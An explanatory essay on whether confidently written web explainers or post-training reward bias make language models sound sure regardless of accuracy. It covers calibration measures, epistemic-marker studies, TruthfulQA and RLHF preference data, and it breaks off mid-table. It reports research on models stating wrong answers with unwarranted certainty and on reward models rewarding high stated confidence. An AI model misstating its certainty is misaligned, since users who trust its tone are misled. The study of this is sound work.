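# Do content-farm explainers teach language models a confident tone that does not track accuracy?

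## What the question asks and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train such models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web. The resulting assistants often give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. One suspected cause is the training text, since the web holds a great many explanatory pages written quickly and in a confident tone to attract search traffic. This explanation is hard to test, partly because "confidence" has several meanings and partly because the explanation depends on several things all being true.

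In an invented example, someone wants to know why a jar of honey has gone grainy and finds two pages. One is an explainer: "Crystallized honey is honey that producers have diluted with cane sugar. Pure honey stays liquid forever. The crystals form when the added sugar separates from the natural honey, so a grainy jar belongs in the bin." The other is a forum reply: "Not an expert, but I think that's just the glucose coming out of solution. Probably happens to most real honey sooner or later, maybe faster with some flowers. Mine went clear again in warm water."

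The forum reply is right. Pure honey crystallizes on its own because it holds more glucose than its water can keep dissolved. But the wording of the two pages doesn't show which one is right, and a reader who went by tone would throw the honey away. The explainer sounds confident because it simply states one thing after another, even though it never uses "certainly" or "without doubt".

### How a model meets such pages

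Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model gets a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the passage is true, so the model learns from false sentences in the same way as from true ones.

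Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions as an assistant would. Given the heading "Why does honey crystallize?", it will continue with text that could plausibly appear under that heading on the web, which may well be an explainer.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it on example answers and then on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers may also train on tasks with checkable results. This training can change a model's tone considerably, so an assistant's confident tone is not by itself evidence that web pages taught it to sound that way.

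### What counts as a content-farm explainer

By 2010, critics were using the name "content farm" for companies that published on a huge scale and chose their topics from search data. *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (Shaver, 2010) described the best known, Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow. It published about 6,000 articles and videos a day from some 10,000 contributors. Its software generated headlines from data on what people were searching for, which keywords advertisers were buying and what pages already existed. An editor proofread each headline, and freelancers picked up the assignments. The company's chief executive had found that assignments generated this way could earn 4.9 times the revenue of editors' ideas. Generative AI has since made writing the articles nearly free.

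A content-farm explainer is a web page that explains a subject in a confident tone and is produced cheaply, with little fact-checking, to attract search traffic. This definition is based on how a page is produced and leaves open whether its claims are true. If it required false claims, such pages would be overconfident by definition, and there would be no need to test whether they are.

It is hard to tell from a single page how it was produced. Google faces a similar difficulty in its spam policies for web search, which prohibit "scaled content abuse", meaning the generation of many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". A reader can't tell from one page how many others like it exist or what its publisher wanted from it. Low pay and high volume also don't establish whether a particular page is accurate. In the comments under Shaver's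 article, people who wrote for Demand Media insisted that editors fact-checked every piece, some against references that the writers had to supply, while other commenters complained of haphazard research. These people have a stake in the matter, so their accounts are weak evidence about the average page, but they are enough to show that a cheaply produced page isn't necessarily wrong. Style doesn't identify content-farm pages either, because a good encyclopedia entry on honey would use the same flat declarative sentences as the bad explainer. Anyone who wants to count content-farm explainers in a collection of billions of pages therefore has to use proxies, such as the web domain or a classifier score.

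### Three quantities called confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for token probabilities, for stated numbers and for wording, and the three can disagree about the same answer.

As a language model writes, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, used these probabilities to measure confidence on multiple-choice questions. They took the probabilities that a model gave to the options A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to one, and treated the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Token probabilities are a less clear measure of confidence in free text, because a low probability may only mean that there are several good ways to phrase the same answer. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language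 Models*, call this kind of confidence internal certainty and point out that users do not normally see it.

A model can also write that it is "90% sure". It generates that number like any other text, so the number need not match the model's token probabilities. Terranova and her colleagues compared the three measures on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by wording and then stated numbers, so it matters which measure a study reports.

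Most readers see a model's confidence only in its wording. An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure a speaker is. Strengtheners such as "certainly" raise the stated certainty, and weakeners such as "perhaps" lower it. Verbalized confidence includes both wording and stated numbers, but not the probabilities the model computes. Markers are vague even when people use them with each other. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers for lower and upper bounds on how sure an AI system seemed to be, the bounds were about 23 percentage points apart on average.

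People also use markers for reasons unrelated to probability. They hedge to be polite, because they are talking to their boss, or to avoid blame later. The forum user's "not an expert" may be modesty more than doubt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that even within a single model, the same marker goes with substantially different levels of internal confidence across question sets, often in line with how hard the questions are.

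### Why a plain statement sounds sure

Most sentences carry no epistemic marker. A plain statement such as "pure honey stays liquid forever" counts as neutral when markers are tallied, somewhere between "certainly" and "perhaps", but readers don't take it as neutral.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this with 25 participants and trivia questions about the capitals of countries that few people know. Participants saw a question and only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. The reply began with a strengthener ("I'm certain it's..."), a weakener ("I think it's...") or a plain opening. Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after either a strengthener or a plain opening, but about 90% chose to look the answer up after a weakener. The sample is small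 and all American, but the gap is so wide that a larger sample would probably not close it.

The likely reason is that in ordinary conversation, people expect cooperative speakers to signal doubt when they have it, so a listener who hears no doubt infers that there is none. That inference is reasonable with a careful human speaker, but it fails when a source leaves out signs of doubt whether or not there is reason for doubt. It also means that authoritative tone (wording that presents claims as settled) comes mostly from the absence of those signs, so a study that searches web pages or model answers for "definitely" and "undoubtedly" will miss nearly all of it.

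Confident wrong answers can also do lasting harm. In a longer version of the game, with 50 rounds and feedback after each, Zhou and colleagues had Marvin give five wrong answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds. Participants who saw these answers averaged 86% in the rounds where Marvin's wording matched its accuracy. Participants whose Marvin had instead hedged five right answers recovered to 98%.

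### Expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the claims that a well-calibrated speaker holds at 70%, about 70% turn out to be right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

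ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It states 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 60 right, and it states 60% on the other 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05. Each group makes up half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

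A model can have an ECE of 0 even if its stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example gets 115 of 200 answers right, or 57.5%. If it had stated 57.5% confidence on every answer, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence would be the same whether an answer was right or wrong.

ECE also requires numerical confidence levels, so someone has to decide what number a plain statement represents, and the score depends on that choice. Suppose a model answers only in plain statements and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.40 if a plain statement counts as 100% sure, and 0.20 if it counts as 80% sure.

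### Yule's Y and decoupling

Confidence expressed in wording is often simpler to measure by counting. Sorting the answers by marker and by correctness gives a table with four cells. The counts below are invented.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | a = 40 | b = 40 |
| Weakener | c = 10 | d = 10 |

Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, proposed a coefficient for tables of this kind, now known as Yule's Y. Cook (2021), in *Yule statistics Y and Q*, gives the standard form:

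Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

In the table, ad and bc are both 400, so Y is 0. The model uses strengtheners four times as often as weakeners, and half the answers in each row are wrong. This is an example of decoupling, where the confidence of the wording is little or no help in judging whether the claim is true. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses "decoupling" for a related idea, a break between rhetorical form and the knowledge behind it, and treats that break as measurable in text.

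If the model instead uses strengtheners on 60 right and 20 wrong answers, and weakeners on 5 right and 15 wrong, then ad is 900, bc is 100, and Y is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. A negative Y would mean that the model sounds surer when it is wrong. For comparison, Y is 0.63 in Yule's own example, a smallpox epidemic in Sheffield in which 95% of vaccinated patients and 50% of unvaccinated patients recovered.

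Yule wanted a measure that would not change merely because one town had vaccinated more people than another. Likewise, Y does not change merely because one model hedges more often than another. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can overrate a model that hardly hedges. A model that used one weakener in a thousand answers, on an answer that happened to be wrong, would score a perfect 1 however many of its strengthened answers were wrong.

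Ulmer and colleagues measured Y for several commercial models and got values ranging from near-perfect use of markers to the reverse. They kept the questions the same and varied the role-play around them, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. So a single value of Y describes a model in one setting and may not hold in another.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect in ordinary question answering. The study put 142 factual questions to five models, each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, and coded the hedges that the models produced unprompted. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If every unhedged answer counts as confident, those rates give a Y of about 0.24, which is a weak link between wording and accuracy. The study also measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly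 chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. The models scored 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Sadi and colleagues grouped answers containing "likely" or "generally" with plain statements, so some of the 75.3% of wrong answers they counted as unhedged may have expressed mild doubt.

### What would have to be true

None of these measurements show where the tone came from. The claim that content-farm explainers teach models a confident tone that does not track accuracy depends on four claims, any of which could be false.

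1. The text is in the training data. Developers filter web text before they train on it, and a filter could remove most content-farm pages.
2. The tone of that text does not track its accuracy. If pages that sound sure were mostly right and hesitant pages mostly wrong, a model that copied both would pick up a sensible habit. The honey example shows that a mismatch can happen, not that it is common.
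3. Models absorb the pattern. A model might instead learn one voice for explainers and another for forum threads, with neither carrying over to the way it answers a user.
4. The pattern survives post-training. Training on ratings and scores could erase a tone that came from the web, or could produce a confident tone without any help from the web.

Each link needs its own evidence. A count of markers in web text, for instance, is relevant to the second link but not the third. We would expect an overconfident assistant if all four links held, but we would also expect one if post-training alone caused the overconfidence.

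"Teach" also implies causation: if a model were trained without these pages, but otherwise in the same way, the confidence of its wording would follow its accuracy more closely. Finding the same tone in the pages and the model isn't enough to show this, since both could simply reflect how people explain things in writing. Deleting the pages isn't quite enough either, because the model would also see fewer facts and might get more answers wrong for that reason alone. A cleaner test would keep the facts and change only the wording.

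The claim can also be read broadly or narrowly. The broad version is that models get their confident tone from confident web text in general. The narrow version, that they get it from content farms in particular, is much harder to support, because encyclopedias, textbooks and news reports also state things without hedging. A model trained without any content-farm pages could still learn to omit hedges from the rest of its data.

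## The view that models copy the web's confident wording

The simplest explanation of an assistant's confident tone is imitation. Pretraining teaches a model to continue web text, and explanatory web pages mostly state their claims without hedging, so the model does too. Even a model that did this task perfectly would have a tone unrelated to accuracy if genre determined how often writers hedged, and writers within each genre hedged true claims as often as false ones.

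### Why lower loss means copying the rate of hedging

In pretraining, the penalty for each token (the loss) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a point in an explainer where the writer may or may not hedge the next claim, and treat the hedge as a single yes-or-no choice. If writers hedge in a fraction p of such cases, and the model gives a hedge the probability q, its average loss is

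L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The loss is lowest there, so the model does best by hedging exactly as often as writers do in the same context, whether or not the claims are true.

Suppose that forum answers contain a hedge 40% of the time and explainers 5% of the time, and that both are right 70% of the time whether or not they hedge. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 answers of each kind, the counts are:

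| | Hedged, right | Hedged, wrong | Unhedged, right | Unhedged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answers | 280 | 120 | 420 | 180 |
| Explainers | 35 | 15 | 665 | 285 |

If an unhedged answer counts as confident, Yule's Y is 0 in both rows. A model that copies these rates and gets 70% of 1,000 answers right will leave 285 of its 300 wrong answers unhedged when it writes like an explainer, and 180 when it writes like a forum user. The forum style sounds less sure overall, but hedges don't help the reader find the wrong answers in either style.

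Training would even discourage a more honest tone. Since 30% of the claims in the explainers are wrong, a model might reasonably hedge 30% of the time. Its average loss at these points would be about 0.40 nats, compared with 0.20 for a model that hedges 5% of the time, as the explainers do.

The problem is worse if the genres differ in accuracy. If forum answers are right 80% of the time and explainers 60%, with the same rates of hedging as before, then 78% of hedged answers in the pooled text are right but only 68% of unhedged ones, which gives a Y of about −0.13. A reader who trusted the more confident wording would do slightly worse than one who ignored it.

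The argument's weak point is its assumption that tone is independent of truth within a genre. A model predicts wording from the question as well as the genre. If writers of explainers hedge more on hard questions, the model with the lowest loss will too. It probably gets more of those questions wrong, so its hedges will carry some information about its accuracy.

But those hedges would follow the writers' doubts, which may differ from the model's. Someone who writes a page about the history of a small village has usually looked up the founding date, so they state it plainly. A model that has seen the page once, or never, may not know the date, but it has learned that such pages state dates plainly. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about stated confidence in general, saying that the model has learned "how people express confidence,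 not how often they are right".

This is probably the best version of the imitation view, because it holds even if web pages are accurate and their authors are well calibrated. If careful local historians can teach a model to sound sure about things it doesn't know, the effect doesn't require careless content-farm explainers, although they could add to it.

### Does genre set the tone of a model's answers?

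On this view, a model should sound more certain when it writes in a more confident genre, even if the facts stay the same. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 one-sentence scientific findings and asked them to paraphrase each one and also to rewrite it as if for The New York Times. Another model then judged whether the certainty had changed. Its judgements agreed with the average human judgement better than a typical individual annotator's did.

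Certainty changed in 48% of Claude 4.5's paraphrases and 75% of its news versions, compared with 38% and 44% for GPT-5.4 nano. These figures count changes in both directions, but across the rewriting tasks most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Claude and Gemini used the wording of science journalism, with openings like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered", and dropped the original hedges. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own "we find". Belem and her colleagues cite earlier work showing that human journalists also overstate research, with about 30% of scientific findings inflated in media coverage.

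This is decent evidence that genre affects a model's tone. But all five models had been through post-training, so it isn't evidence about where they learned the genre. A request for newspaper style also isn't much like an ordinary question, which an assistant could answer in any of several voices.

Another kind of test measures how well models can judge the certainty of a particular claim. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change labels many statements in its reports with its experts' confidence, from low to very high. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to supply them. The best model without web search got 48.7% right, compared with 25% for random guessing and 36.2% for non-experts. Most models overstated the experts' confidence, particularly on statements labelled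 low or medium. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.3% right, presumably because it could find the reports or text based on them.

Models can identify some of the climate statements that experts doubted, so the strict form of the argument, that tone is purely a matter of genre, is too strong. But they capture only part of the experts' doubt, and their errors tend toward overconfidence, as the imitation view predicts. Part of that tendency may come from post-training, since these models were also finished assistants.

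### What happened when researchers put markers in the prompt

The best-known evidence for the imitation view is several years old. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added epistemic markers to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and had the model complete the answer. They tested 50 of these phrases on four sets of questions, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-3. Kaitlyn Zhou also led the later Marvin experiments.

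On the same set of questions about capital cities, GPT-3 got 14% right after "We realize it's" and 100% right after many other phrases. Its accuracy averaged 40% after strengtheners and 47% after weakeners, even though people who say they are certain are presumably right more often. Most of the loss came from factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that whatever follows is true.

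The same pattern appeared in five other models on one of the question sets, though the gap was smaller in the strongest one. GPT-4 got 79% right after boosters, which are phrases like "I'm certain", and 82% after hedges. GPT-3 got 39% and 47%.

Results for more recent models are more mixed. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements and checked how well the models' probabilities matched their accuracy. "Possibly" improved this match more consistently than numerical expressions of doubt did, but the effects varied by model, and in two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models "certainly" also reduced overconfidence. The study measured calibration rather than accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 result, but it is a reason not to assume that result describes how models respond to certainty in general.

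These experiments also don't directly address the question about tone. The researchers chose the wording and measured whether the answer was right, while the imitation view is about the wording a model produces on its own.

A smaller but more direct test in the 2023 paper gave GPT-3 about 50 worked examples in which the answer was hedged whenever GPT-3 had given the correct answer a low probability. On 100 new questions, GPT-3 was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% of the time when it didn't. When the examples used strengtheners to mark high probability, it was right about 80% of the time with a strengthener and 79% without. So once GPT-3 had examples to follow, its hedges gave some indication of which answers were less likely to be right, but its expressions of certainty gave almost no indication of which were more likely to be right.

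### Who says "I'm sure" on the web?

To find out why strengtheners hurt, Zhou and her co-authors looked at the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. They counted how often 12 phrases appeared in its Stack Exchange portion, which comes from question-and-answer sites. Weakeners were about twice as common in answers as in questions, while strengtheners were less than half as common. They suggested that GPT-3 was mimicking this pattern. On this account, "I'm certain it's" resembles the writing of someone asking a question, who usually doesn't have the answer.

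| Occurrences per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weakeners (5 phrases) | 222 | 436 |
| Strengtheners (7 phrases) | 280 | 104 |
| Strengtheners without "I know" | 34 | 35 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction from the published counts. Without "I know", strengtheners are equally common in questions and answers. "I know" in a question often has little to do with confidence in an answer, as in "I know how to sort a list, but how do I sort it by date?" The difference in weakeners is more robust, since the other four phrases are still about twice as common in answers when "I think" is left out.

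This is a problem for the simple view that the web teaches models to answer confidently. On Stack Exchange, the people who answer questions are the ones who hedge, so a model that copied them would say "I think" fairly often. If assistants rarely do, either they learned to answer from some other part of the web, such as explainers, or post-training removed the habit. The counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

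The researchers also read samples of posts and found askers using "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and answerers using "I think" to correct someone politely. Of 100 uses of "100%" outside computer code, only 3 expressed complete certainty, and 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure". A model could copy this usage faithfully and still sound confident or doubtful in ways that are a poor guide to how likely its answers are to be right.

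The 12 phrases together occur only about once per 1,850 words of the answers, so the counts leave out the plain statements that would account for most of the authoritative tone.

### Comparing the markers in web text and model answers

Ulmer and colleagues extended the comparison beyond one website, counting epistemic markers in 10,000 news articles, 1,000 papers from the preprint site arXiv, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright works. The mix of markers and the use of percentages both varied by type of text. The number 100 was especially common in news articles, often in quotations from people who said they were completely certain.

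Then they put questions from a range of academic subjects to six commercial models and checked whether the markers that were common in the text were also common in the answers. They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 if they do so for half the pairs, and −1 if they do so for none. For markers, τ was between 0.33 and 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that roughly 67% to 77% of the pairs were in the same order in the text and the answers. For percentages, the correlations were weaker, from 0.06 to 0.47.

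One would expect this if models pick up their markers from text, but also if they merely write normal English. "Could" is more common than "undoubtedly" in almost any kind of writing, so two unrelated collections of English would probably give a positive τ too. It would be more telling if a model matched the text it had trained on more closely than it matched other text. Ulmer and colleagues couldn't test this because the companies don't publish their training data, and they say they don't know whether these four collections were part of it.

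None of the four samples consisted of explainers. The news sample is perhaps the nearest, but news articles quote named people and report events, while an eHow page mostly gives instructions. The rankings also don't show how often a model leaves out markers entirely. Two writers might have the same ranking, with "could" above "probably" and "probably" above "undoubtedly", even if one hedged ten times as often.

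### Copied falsehoods are a separate matter

Models that imitate the web also repeat false things that people often write, and this effect is better documented. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called these errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high likelihood under the model's training distribution. GPT-3's multiplication errors wouldn't count, since a model that learned its training text better would make fewer of them but more imitative falsehoods.

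TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best result came from that same model with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

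Lin and her colleagues made the questions hard on purpose, dropping many that GPT-3 consistently got right, so 58% is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary questions. To check whether the odd style of the questions had caused the larger models' mistakes, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on these. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. These results are good evidence that the models had learned the misconceptions from text.

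Other researchers have since found several problems with the benchmark. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of the sampled questions online, where later models could have trained on them. Lin's team released a two-choice version in 2025 to remove some shortcuts from the original multiple-choice format, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, showed that the two-choice version also has shortcuts. A simple classifier given only an answer's negation, hedging and length, without the question, could tell right answers from wrong ones 69% of the time.

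Most of that came from negation, which makes sense because the right answer to a question about a myth is often "no". Hedging contributed a little, and in this case hedged answers were more likely to be true. So a model could raise its score slightly by choosing cautious wording, regardless of what it had learned about the subject.

These problems matter a lot for scores on the multiple-choice versions and comparisons between recent models, which according to Namjoo and colleagues now come close to the human baseline on the two-choice version. They matter less for the original finding, which came from people judging models' free-form answers. It still seems right that next-token training can teach a model popular falsehoods.

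This doesn't show that the model learned its tone in the same way. A model might repeat the false claim about grainy honey but write "I think it may have sugar added", copying the content but not the tone. Or it might state a village's founding date without hedging and get it wrong, although no page gives that date. In *TruthfulQA*, one of GPT-3's false answers was a hedged misconception, that people who crack their knuckles a lot "may develop arthritis".

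The benchmark can't show whether a model's score rose because it dropped some false beliefs or because it became more willing to express doubt, since it scores tone only indirectly. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" is truthful, and a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%. Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately for this reason.

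The distinction also affects what developers could do about the problem. Deleting pages that contain a false claim may stop a model from repeating that claim, but it won't do much to change the flat tone in which the model states everything else, because accurate pages use that tone too.

### Similar wording doesn't identify its source

The main objection to the imitation view is that nearly all the evidence for it is a resemblance between models' wording and the web's, which could have other explanations. The people who write example answers for post-training use the same English as everyone else, and both their examples and the reward models independently influence how certain an assistant sounds. An assistant that learned none of the web's tone in pretraining could still pick up much of it in post-training.

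Researchers can trace a model's wording to its source more reliably when every stage of training is public. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) did this for a different kind of wording, the formula chatbots use to deny being conscious. She searched the pretraining and post-training data of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and sampled the models' output at 66 points during pretraining and after each of three stages of OLMo 2's post-training. The formula was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used later, which contain about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. A small amount of text late in training can evidently teach a model a stock phrase that rarely appears on the web.

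Plain statements are harder to trace than a stock phrase. They are common throughout both kinds of data, so counting them can't show that they were absent from one stage and arrived in another. Šekrst's models were also small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. But when she left out the special formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant, the post-trained models largely went back to describing themselves as the base model had. If confidence works in a similar way, the same model could have one tone as an assistant and another when it continues a web page, and measuring its tone in web-page continuations would be a poor guide to its tone as an assistant.

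Studying base models may not fully solve this problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models, such as those in the Llama and Mistral families, may have trained on text that other language models wrote. For that reason, it treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example. In a newer base model, confident wording that looks like it came from human writers on the web may have come from an earlier assistant's answers, pasted into a web page.

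## The view that post-training rewards sounding sure

The rival view is that the web's tone hardly matters, because developers train the base model further on people's ratings and on scored tasks, and both favour answers that sound sure. If the base model writes without hedges even some of the time, post-training will make that its usual way of answering. People who hold this view can accept that explainers are overconfident, but they would expect much the same assistant if web text were more carefully written.

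### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Developers call training on raters' choices reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model gives each answer a score, R, so that the scores predict which of two answers raters will prefer:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

An answer's accuracy affects its score in this formula only through the raters' judgments. If they overlook an error, or don't mind it, an answer containing it will score as well as a correct one.

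Suppose raters choose an unhedged answer over an otherwise identical hedged one 55% of the time. The answers' reward scores then differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training then amplifies this small gap. Developers train the assistant to earn high scores while staying close to the model it started from. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller β lets the assistant move further from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.20 cuts the odds of a hedge by a factor of about 7.4.

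Here is what that would do to a model that began with fairly useful hedges. The starting rates are invented.

| | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | Yule's Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| After | 17% | 5% | 0.30 |

Y stays the same because the penalty falls equally on right and wrong answers. The remaining hedges are as informative as before, but 83% of wrong answers now have no hedge, up from 40%. So an even penalty on hedging preserves the link between wording and accuracy but leaves readers with few signs of doubt. Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution, so the example only shows that a slight bias among raters could be enough to produce this effect.

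### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

There is good evidence that raters have this bias. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some texts and cautious and unfamiliar with the topic in others, and the rest had no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers were told to check claims on Google or Wikipedia and mark factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

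| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers' ranking is shaky, since their sample of 300 answers had only about 60 in each of five styles, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, and the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive text.

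A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, and those scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. That could mean that raters like assertive answers, or that good answers strike people as assertive. Clearer evidence comes from an earlier part of the study, which estimated how much each kind of fault lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, far more than a factual error did. A model trained on such scores would be rewarded more for making something up than for declining to answer.

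Raters may favor confident answers partly because they don't see the consequences when those answers are wrong. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong. A rater who compares two answers about honey and moves on to the next pair may never learn whether the confident one was right.

Hosking and his colleagues have less evidence that the bias ends up in the models. At the same level of quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere trained on preference scores by a different method. The two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

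### How often models hedged in 2023

The study with the imaginary agent Marvin also tested real models, and it contains the fullest case against post-training. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models between June and November 2023. They asked each question with 49 different prompts, for 125,244 queries in all. One prompt was the question alone, and the others also asked for step-by-step reasoning, an expression of certainty or doubt, or both.

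When asked only the question, models used an epistemic marker in just 5% of answers. Asking for reasoning raised that to 16%, and asking for markers raised it to 65%. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of answers on average and weakeners in 14%, though two of the smaller models used weakeners more often.

Answers with strengtheners were wrong 47% of the time. People usually quote this figure, and it's bad, but the markers were still somewhat informative, because answers with weakeners were wrong 68% of the time. Together these rates give a Y of about 0.22, close to the 0.24 calculated earlier from the rates of hedging in Sadi and colleagues' newer study. However, a user who simply asked a question would almost never see a marker.

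Zhou and her colleagues compared models at different stages of training to find out where this came from. They tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family (a base model, one trained on example answers and one trained with RLHF) and the base and chat versions of Llama 2. When prompted for markers, the base models and the GPT-3 model trained only on example answers used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF models used more strengtheners.

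This result is some evidence against the view that the web teaches models to say "I'm certain". It is weaker evidence against the view that the web teaches them to state things plainly, because the comparison counted strengtheners and weakeners but not answers with neither. The Llama 2 comparison also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of training on example answers, since the chat models had both.

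### Reward scores for plain statements and hedges

Zhou and her colleagues then used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions like "What is the capital of Palau?" Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's". The Marvin experiment allows a comparison with people.

| Opening | Participants who relied on it | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 4.03 |
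| Strengthener | 89% | 0.82 |
| Weakener | 10% | −1.86 |

People trusted plain openings and strengtheners about equally, but the reward model scored plain openings much higher. Training with that reward model would therefore discourage strengtheners and, even more, weakeners, leaving plain statements. This matches how the models answered the plain question.

The raters' own preferences were much milder, and seem to reflect a dislike of doubt more than a liking for certainty. In four of the preference datasets behind the reward model, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

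These counts don't control for quality. A hedged answer may lose because it is vague or unhelpful, and a rater who rejects it for that reason isn't biased. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the reward scores. By the formula above, a gap of 5.9 points between plain openings and weakeners means that the plain one should win more than 99% of the time, but the raters' choices are far less lopsided. The reward model may have exaggerated their preference, or its scores for a fragment like "I think it's" may be a poor guide to how it would score a whole reply.

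### The same answer with a different confidence score

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score answers higher when they state high confidence. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and made two copies of each answer, adding a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and a score from 0 to 3 to the other. The copies were otherwise identical, so quality couldn't explain a preference. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for answers people had rejected.

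The team then trained assistants to see whether this bias mattered. All the versions below started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the results are for multiple-choice common-sense questions. AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 again means chance.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 0.21 | 0.59 | 72% |
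| Plus ordinary RLHF | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76% |
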